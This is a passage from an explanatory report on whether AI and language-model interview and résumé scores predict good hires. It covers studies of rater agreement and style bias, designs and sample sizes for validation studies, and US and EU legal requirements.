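A second model is closer to a second rater, and the models often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha across all nine was 0.52. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro ranked the ten answers with a correlation of only 0.31, while Claude Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from different companies, reached 0.87. On the answers about tough feedback and conflict, GPT-5.4-pro always gave "Leaning No Hire" and GPT-5.4-mini always gave "Leaning Hire". With only ten answers, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8, so these results are weak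 evidence about which particular models agree. Still, a vendor that switches models has in effect changed its rater and needs to check the scores again, even if the guide stays the same.

The audit also reports that the same answer's score can move two levels depending on the type of question, but its data can't support that because each question had its own answer. The researchers acknowledge that they had no human ratings of the answers.

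### Which model, and how much guidance?

Stockdale and colleagues, cited by Alsayed, studied how the choice of model, the prompt and the design of the evaluation influence interview scores. Rubin and Grissom (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, measured the effects of model and prompt on the scoring of answers about hiring. They had asked aspiring school principals in Tennessee to choose between a strict teacher with excellent results and a popular one with weaker results, and collected 188 written replies. In interviews, 124 of the aspiring principals also explained how they would fill vacancies with good teachers.

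Trained people scored the replies with a detailed guide. Six language models then scored them in three ways: with the guide alone, with examples added, and with examples and the reasons for their marks. The researchers ran each model ten times and averaged the marks, because trials on a separate part of the data had shown little gain beyond about ten runs. The table shows how closely those averages agreed with the average human mark on 141 written replies, first with the guide alone and then with explained examples.

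| Scorer | Strength of the reasoning | Which teacher the person preferred | What the person prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.63 → 0.74 | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.62 → 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.59 → 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 → 0.74 | 0.91 → 0.96 | 0.48 → 0.63 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 0.40 → 0.60 | 0.73 → 0.89 | 0.39 → 0.54 |
| Human scorers with one another | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.56 |

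Every model did best on the middle column, where the reply usually states the answer outright. Judging the quality of the reasoning was harder, and on that task the human raters agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them. Scoring an interview is closer to that task.

Examples with explanations helped the weaker models most. They also reintroduce human judgement, because someone has to choose and mark them. A few marked examples can affect every later score, so the person who picks them has more influence than any one of HireVue's 30 raters did.

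The models have higher correlations than the people in the last column, but the comparison favors the models because it sets each one against the average of several people's scores, and people only against one another. If two people scored each reply and their scores correlated at 0.56, a third equally good person's scores would correlate at about 0.63 with their average. By that standard, the better models were about as good as one more trained scorer, which is still impressive for software that costs a few dollars to run.

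The models also gave higher scores than the human scorers. The human average for reasoning was 2.88 out of 5, and the six models' averages ran from 3.12 to 3.38. This difference matters mainly if an employer uses a fixed pass mark. Rubin and Grissom found no sign that the models treated people differently by race or sex beyond what the human scorers did. They say they didn't test whether the human scores were valid.

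### Repeatable scores that missed the recruiters' choices

*Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?* (Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues, 2024), an early test, found that a score can be consistent and still match human ratings poorly. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 transcripts of interviews that 685 people had recorded for a fictitious management traineeship. GPT-4's scores explained 53% of the variation in trained observers' ratings of extraversion but only 11% for conscientiousness. A small model trained on the same observers' ratings explained 36% and 23%, respectively. When the researchers told GPT-4 which aspect of conscientiousness each question was meant to bring out, the figure for that trait rose to about 40%, so part of the weakness came from the instructions.

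Overall interview performance was a different matter. GPT-4's marks correlated 0.83 between two runs on the same transcripts, and 0.85 between interviews that 145 people recorded at least seven months apart. Yet against professional recruiters' marks the explained variation was below zero for both models. That sounds impossible, but the measure used, R², also penalises a difference in level. If the model's marks and the recruiters' marks have the same spread, correlate at r, and differ on average by d standard deviations, then

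R² = 2r − 1 − d²

A model that ranked people much as the recruiters did (r = 0.75) but scored everyone one standard deviation higher would get an R² of −0.5. So a negative R² alone doesn't prove that the ranking was bad. Both models were lenient.

The researchers tested the ranking more directly by simulating hiring decisions. With fewer than ten traineeship places, less than 10% of the models' picks matched the recruiters', and the overlap exceeded half only with more than 200 places. Many candidates had tied high scores. Leaving the job description out of the prompt made the models even more lenient. The recruiters' average score had a reliability of only 0.56, which limited how well any model could match it.

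Later models with better scoring guides have come much closer to human marks. In the working paper *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues had a chatbot ask 130 students and 88 working adults 15 questions about past behaviour at work, which they answered by typing. Three trained people rated every answer against descriptions of low, middle and high behaviour. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, received the same descriptions but no rated examples. Its scores correlated 0.68 with the raters' average for the students and 0.73 for the working adults. A smaller language model trained on human ratings reached 0.55 and 0.66.

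In a pilot on 203 Swiss interviews, Llama's scores correlated only 0.48 with the raters' scores. Those raters had conducted the interviews in person, while Llama had translated transcripts. In the chatbot study, the people and the software read the same words, which may explain much of the improvement.

Sylvara and colleagues also went beyond human ratings, which few studies of language-model scoring have done. They asked the participants about six outcomes, including their job performance, stress and how often they helped colleagues or took on extra work. They tested whether adding Llama's personality scores to a personality questionnaire improved predictions of these outcomes. Some of the scores explained a further 4% to 8% of the variation in helping and extra work, but none added anything for job performance.

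The researchers made 60 such comparisons for Llama, across five traits, six outcomes and two samples. Nine were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about three. All the outcomes were self-reported, with performance measured by statements such as "I am very competent at what I do". No supervisor rated the participants, and no participant was applying for a job. The study shows that a language model can follow a guide about as well as trained raters can, but it offers only weak evidence on whether the resulting score predicts anything an employer would notice.

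### Changing one thing in the answer

A developer can check part of a score's validity without any ratings or performance records. The method is to take an answer, change one thing, and score it again. If the change removes something the job requires, the mark should fall. If it alters only the style, the mark should stay the same. For Joan, who refused to hire out the scaffold tower, the inspector's guide implies these results:

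| Version of Joan's answer | Expected mark |
|---|---|
| She refused, recorded the reason and offered a checked tower | 5 |
| She refused, but recorded nothing and offered nothing | 3 |
| She let the builder take the tower | 1 |
| The first version, with "I think" and "sort of" in most sentences | 5 |
| The first version, with the name of a famous hire firm added | 5 |

Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) ran the style test on a large scale in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*. They collected 100 software interview questions and prepared a good answer to each. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer with hedges such as "perhaps" and "it seems", and the researchers checked by hand that the content was the same. Seven language models scored sets of ten answers on a five-point guide, 20 times for each style.

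The confident answers averaged 3.28 and the hedged ones 2.61, and every model scored the confident answers higher. The abstract reports that hedging lowered ratings by 25.6%, but the drop is about 20%; the confident answers scored about 26% higher than the hedged ones. The models also put fewer of the hedging candidates through to the next stage. In 22 interviews scored by Llama 70B and examined more closely, the model credited 7 of the 11 confident candidates with at least a basic grasp of the technical material, but only 2 of the 11 hedging ones. Hedging changed its assessment of what the candidates knew, as well as of how they spoke.

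Kharchenko's team worry that the penalty for hedging could hurt women, who hedge more in interviews. They cite 22.1 hedges per thousand words for women and 20.3 for men, so the average woman would lose far less than the 0.67 points in the experiment. Someone of either sex who hedges constantly could lose that much. The models were also small for their time, so the penalty may be a different size in the best current ones.

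Whether the penalty is a mistake depends on the job. A call-centre worker has to sound sure of the refund policy, so a garbled answer is evidence of how they would do the work. The cleanest solution is to score communication separately, so that style can affect that mark but not the marks for safety or problem solving. Changing style alone is also difficult, because a shorter version easily loses the detail that earned the mark. In Alsayed's final test, GPT-5.4-mini was told to keep the content the same across three wordings, but according to the reference labels, it failed in 25 of 72 groups.

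One pair of answers is weak evidence of a style penalty. If a model's marks vary by 0.42 points between runs, the difference between two marks varies by about 0.6, enough to hide a penalty of 0.3. Averaging the difference across 100 pairs reduces the uncertainty to about 0.06, which would make the penalty easy to detect.

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, a 2026 conference paper by Castleman, Shen and colleagues, turns both tests into a formal method for résumés. The method divides everything on a résumé into attributes that are relevant or irrelevant to a given job. If one candidate has all of another's relevant attributes and at least one more, a valid screener must prefer the candidate with more. If the two have the same relevant attributes, it must treat them as equals. The researchers generated résumés from 186 real job advertisements, removed or added one to three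 qualifications, and asked nine models to pick the better candidate or decline to choose.

Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 99% of pairs when three qualifications were changed. When one was changed, it did so in 87% or 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés, while GPT-4o-mini did so in only 50% or 59%. Most mistakes were refusals to choose, and all but the smallest model rarely picked the worse candidate. Accuracy fell by an average of 9 percentage points on real résumés posted online.

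When two résumés were equal and differed only in signs of race or sex, the right response was to decline to choose. On software jobs, GPT-5 declined in 98% of pairs and Gemma 3 12B in 37%. Llama 3.3 70B declined in 96%, but it also declined in 26% of the pairs where one candidate was plainly better. A model that never chose anyone would pass this test perfectly, and an interview score that never changed would also pass the style test. Both tests are therefore worth running only alongside tests in which the candidates differ in quality.

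### What these tests leave open

Castleman's team describe passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for validity in real use. The tests take the list of relevant qualifications from the job advertisement, so if an employer asks for a degree that makes no difference to the work, a model is counted as wrong for ignoring it. An interview guide can cause the same problem. Suppose Ruth's insurer writes one that rewards taking personal charge, while its best claims handlers are careful people who ask colleagues for help. A model could follow that guide exactly, give the same score when only the style of an answer changes, and still choose the wrong people.

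The tests also compare candidates who are identical except for one thing. Real finalists differ in many ways at once. For example, one may have refused an unsafe hire while another has trained six new staff. No rule about extra qualifications settles which matters more, and most hiring decisions involve this kind of comparison. The tests can't detect a candidate who has invented the whole story either, because a well-told invention contains all the right evidence.

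A score that fails a style test may still predict well. If confident speakers sell more, for example, a penalty for hedging would help to predict sales. Only records of job performance could settle the question, and language models may soon supply some of those records too. *From Text to Insight* (2026) tested GPT-5 and other models as raters of 744 pieces of knowledge work, comparing their ratings with a consensus of outside experts. If an employer used one model to score both the interviews and the later work, the two sets of scores might correlate well partly because the model gives higher scores to a certain way of writing.

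## What test would show that a score predicts good hires?

An employer can find out whether a score predicts good hires only by comparing scores with records of how people did the job. Ruth's insurer, which wants better claims handlers, could score the handlers it already employs. It could also score new applicants and keep the scores secret until it knows how the hires turned out. Or it could randomly choose which applicants' scores the recruiters see. Each option costs more than the one before it and supports a stronger conclusion.

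### Scoring the current staff

Suppose the insurer has 150 claims handlers. It asks them all to record answers to the interview questions, scores the recordings and correlates the scores with last year's performance ratings. This concurrent study takes a few weeks. If the correlation is zero, the insurer can be fairly confident that the true correlation among its staff is no higher than about 0.16, and it might reasonably stop there.

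A positive result is harder to interpret. The handlers have no job at stake, and many of the people who were bad at the work have already left. The main danger, though, is experience. Someone who has handled claims for ten years can talk easily about disputed invoices because the job taught them to, and they probably also do the job better than a newcomer. Say that scores correlate 0.40 with years of service and that years of service correlate 0.30 with performance. The insurer would then find a correlation of 0.12 between score and performance even if the score were useless for comparing two people with equal experience. If it found 0.24, the correlation at equal experience would be

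(0.24 − 0.40 × 0.30) / √((1 − 0.40²)(1 − 0.30²)) = 0.14

The insurer can make this adjustment because it knows when each handler joined. It can't adjust for everything else the job has taught them.

### Scoring applicants and hiding the scores

In a predictive study with hidden scores, the software scores every applicant's recorded interview, but someone outside the hiring team keeps the scores secret. Recruiters hire as usual. A year later, supervisors rate the hires, also without seeing the scores, because a supervisor who knows that a new hire scored 92 may rate them generously. Researchers then compare the scores with the ratings.

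These scores come from people who wanted the job and had not yet learned it from this employer, so they provide evidence much closer to what the employer needs. The three-company study in India and China hid its scores in this way but followed applicants only as far as the hiring decision. Four of HireVue's five studies followed people into the job, but the researchers knew too little about how the employers had used the scores.

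This design misleads mainly because rejected applicants have no performance ratings, which usually makes a useful score look weaker than it is. People who leave before their first rating also have none. The insurer should decide beforehand whether to count an early departure as a bad outcome, since deciding afterwards would let it choose whichever option makes the results look better.

### How many hires does it take?

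The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the 5% significance level. The number of people needed is roughly

n = (2.802 / arctanh r)² + 3

where r is the true correlation among the people measured. The 2.802 is the sum of 1.960, for the 5% threshold, and 0.842, for the 80% chance. The function arctanh r, which equals ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), stretches the correlation scale so that chance error is about the same size everywhere on it.

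| True correlation among the people measured | People with performance ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.32 (the average for structured interviews scored by people) | 74 |
| 0.24 (the average in HireVue's five studies) | 134 |
| 0.12 (Amazon's software and overall performance) | 543 |
| 0.10 | 783 |

If the insurer hired twelve handlers every month and a fifth of them left within the year, it would need about 168 hires to end up with 134 ratings. That is 14 months of hiring, plus a year's wait for the last group. Few employers hire that many people for one job. The rest could pool their data with others filling the same job, or rely on a vendor's studies of similar jobs.

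Even a test with 134 people gives only a rough estimate. If the observed correlation were 0.24, the 95% range would run from about 0.07 to 0.39, so the insurer would know that the score probably predicted better than chance, but not whether it predicted well enough to be useful.

Small studies can also mislead when vendors choose which ones to publish. In a study of 40 people, a true correlation of 0.24 reaches significance only about one time in three, and only when the observed correlation is at least 0.31. A vendor that ran twelve such studies and advertised only the four significant ones would overstate its product's validity, even if every number it published were accurate.

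### Correcting for the people nobody hired

Range restriction lowers the correlation among the people hired, and the standard correction is the formula from the dispute over human interviews. If the correlation among hires is 0.24 and applicants' scores vary 1.5 times as much as hires' scores (U = 1.5), the corrected correlation is about 0.35. The bell-curve formula then gives an applicant in the top half of the scores a 61% chance of being in the top half for performance, compared with 58% without the correction.

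The correction assumes that performance rises with the score in a straight line, even in the range where the employer hired nobody, and that performance varies equally around that line at every score. It also assumes that the employer selected people by the score itself, or that any other criteria it used don't predict performance beyond what the score does. This last assumption is usually false in studies where recruiters didn't see the scores, because they chose people for their own reasons.

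The error can be large. Suppose the score correlates 0.24 with performance and 0.50 with the recruiters' judgement among all applicants, and the recruiters' judgement correlates 0.30 with performance. The insurer hires the top tenth by that judgement. The hires' scores are still 89% as spread out as the applicants', so U is only 1.12. But the correlation between score and performance among the hires falls to about 0.13, because a weak scorer whom recruiters hired anyway usually had something else in their favour. The standard correction raises it to only 0.15, far short of the true 0.24. Detecting the uncorrected figure would take about 430 rated hires instead of 134. A fuller correction exists for this case, but it needs the recruiters' ratings of all applicants, and many employers throw away the ratings of those they reject.

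Sackett's group and its critics had to argue about U, the ratio of the spread of scores among applicants to the spread among hires, because old studies seldom recorded it. An employer that has scored all its applicants can calculate U directly. A U of 1.5 taken from a textbook would be hard to justify here. If the insurer hired the top tenth of applicants by the recruiters' judgement, that judgement would have to correlate about 0.8 with the hidden scores to narrow their spread that much. A careful report gives the uncorrected correlation first, then the corrected one with its U and the source of that U.

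### Drawing lots

Neither of these studies shows that using the score leads to better hires. A score could predict performance and still add nothing if recruiters had already noticed whatever it measures. To find out, the insurer could randomly assign applicants to two groups, show recruiters the scores for only one group, and later compare how well the hires from each group do the job. Jabarian and Henkel's experiment in the Philippines used a similar design, but it randomised who conducted the interview, and human recruiters did all the rating.

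The insurer should reserve separate vacancies for each group. If both compete for the same twelve places, a strong applicant with a visible score can take a place from one without a visible score, and the comparison will exaggerate the difference between the groups.

A randomised experiment tests the score together with how recruiters use it, and this is the main reason its results mislead. A good score will seem useless if recruiters ignore it, and a worthless one may seem to help if seeing it makes recruiters read applications more carefully. The result applies to the software as those recruiters used it, so a vendor can't assume it holds for an employer that automatically rejects applicants below a pass mark.

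It also takes a lot of people. Suppose the insurer hires one applicant in ten. Choosing purely by a score with a correlation of 0.24 would put the average hire 0.42 standard deviations above the average applicant, as before, against 0.23 for an unstructured interview at 0.13. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, d = 0.193, it would need

2 × (2.802 / d)² ≈ 420 hires in each group

from some 8,400 applicants. Large call-centre employers can manage that. The insurer probably can't.

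A cheaper variant is a lottery among borderline applicants. Recruiters identify the applicants they consider acceptable but not outstanding, and the insurer fills a few places from this group by lot. It then has performance records for people it would normally have turned away, including some with low scores, though a few may be worse than those it would have chosen.

### What American law requires

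Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination in hiring by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts also apply it to neutral-looking practices that exclude one group more than another, which lawyers call disparate or adverse impact. Applicants must first show that a particular practice caused the gap. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Even then, applicants can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap.

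The statute doesn't define job-related. Four federal agencies set out a way to prove it in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under the Guidelines, an employer needs no validity study at all if its selection process has no adverse impact, which the agencies generally judge by the four-fifths rule. If there is an adverse impact, the employer can rely on any of three kinds of evidence:

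- Criterion-related evidence links the procedure statistically to important parts of job performance.
- Content evidence shows that the procedure is a representative sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist.
- Construct evidence shows that the procedure measures a characteristic that matters for doing the job well.

The Guidelines formally accept evidence other than proof of prediction, but most interview scores have fewer options. They rule out relying on content evidence for traits such as personality, judgement and leadership. A construct argument, according to the section on technical standards in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), should rest on one or more criterion-related studies of the job in question. So a vendor that sells a score for "composure" needs performance data. The score's 0.69 correlation with trained raters supports the claim that it measures composure,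 but does not show whether composure matters for claims handling.

Under the Guidelines, evidence that justifies using a score as a pass mark may not justify using it to rank people, if ranking has the greater adverse impact. The Guidelines set no minimum sample. The Code of Federal Regulations (2000) text leaves the sample size to the employer, lets it group jobs with substantially the same major duties, and doesn't require it to hire anyone just to make a study possible. An employer may use a vendor's study but remains responsible for compliance, and promotional literature doesn't count as evidence.

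The federal government is now dismantling this framework. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to use disparate-impact liability as little as possible. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concluding that the Guidelines' validation rules are unlawful, partly because they are burdensome, with 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for content and 25 for construct. Under the Office's reading, selection procedures are presumptively job-related, and only an irrational or arbitrary one can create liability. Almost any interview score would pass that test, including one that reproduces a crowd's ratings of mock interviews, as long as speaking well had some plausible bearing on the job.

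That opinion does not have the force of law, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, and employers can still lose such cases. Former leaders of the enforcement agencies also object that its reasoning relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

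The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to withdraw the Guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins, which warns that such dates often slip. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Withdrawal would not change Title VII. Rejected applicants could still sue, state agencies could still enforce their own laws, and employers would still have to prove job-relatedness, but there would be no official method for proving it. It is unclear whether courts will keep using the old method, so an employer that destroys its validity records now is taking a considerable risk.

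OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed the Guidelines from its regulations on federal agencies' hiring, but it still requires selection methods to be job-related and based on a sound job analysis. The rule took effect on 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Some states and cities have added their own rules. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, which compares results by sex and race, so a tool that assigned scores at random would probably do very well.

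### What the profession asks for

The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, the main American body for psychologists who study work, publishes *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*. The fifth edition, from 2018, treats validity as a single question that several sources of evidence can help answer, including how scores relate to job performance, the content of the procedure and its internal structure. It doesn't require a prediction study in every case, since a small employer may be unable to run one.

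The society's 2023 recommendations on AI-based assessments are more direct. They call for scores that accurately predict job performance or another relevant outcome, stay consistent when people retake the assessment, and relate clearly to the job. They also call for fairness and for documentation that an auditor can check. Unlike the American rules, they apply whether or not any group has fared worse. But nobody enforces them, so they matter mainly when a buyer or a court asks why a vendor ignored them.

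### What Europe will require from December 2027

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Providers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep technical documentation, design for human oversight, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions. Employers will have to follow those instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep its logs and tell candidates that they are using it.

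These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and moved the start date for employment systems to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. Systems already on the market by then fall under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, notes that the amendment also clarifies this grace period. A vendor could therefore sell a tool before the deadline and stay outside most of the rules for years, although replacing the language model that does the scoring might well count as a significant change.

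The EU AI Act mostly requires documentation and risk control. It also requires accuracy but doesn't specify what the score must be accurate about, so a provider could probably comply by reporting how closely its scores match those of trained raters. Providers must also have a system for monitoring their products in use, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains, and the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template. The template might include evidence on how hires turned out, but the Act doesn't require this.

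One part of the Act has applied since February 2025. It bans software that infers emotions from people's faces or voices at work, and the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. The "positive emotion" score from the three-company study would probably be illegal in Europe today, however well it predicted good hires.

### Questions to put to a vendor

An employer can ask most of these before signing anything. They follow the chain from ratings to job performance.

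1. Who gave the ratings that you trained the software on or checked it against, and how well did two of them agree? Without the second figure, nobody can tell whether a correlation of 0.6 with the ratings is good.
2. Did anyone appear in both the training data and the test data? If so, the agreement figures are probably too high, as the MIT model's were at first.
3. Which version of the software produced these figures? If a different language model does the scoring now, the agreement with raters needs measuring again.
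4. How closely do the scores match when the same applicant is interviewed again a few weeks later, with different questions? Low repeatability limits every later link.
5. Which job did the interviewees in your studies want, if any? Volunteers and current staff give weaker evidence about applicants.
6. What did the job analysis for our vacancy find, and which of your scores should we therefore ignore? A vendor that recommends all of them has probably not done one.
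7. When you write "hiring outcomes", do you mean who got the job or how they did in it? If it is who got the job, could the recruiters see the scores?
8. How many people had performance records, who rated them and when, and what was the correlation before any correction? If you corrected it, where did the U come from?
9. How many studies of job performance have you run in total, and may we see the ones that found nothing?
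10. Does your evidence support ranking our finalists, or only screening out the weakest applicants?
11. Will you score all our applicants for a year and keep the results from our recruiters and supervisors until we have rated the hires?
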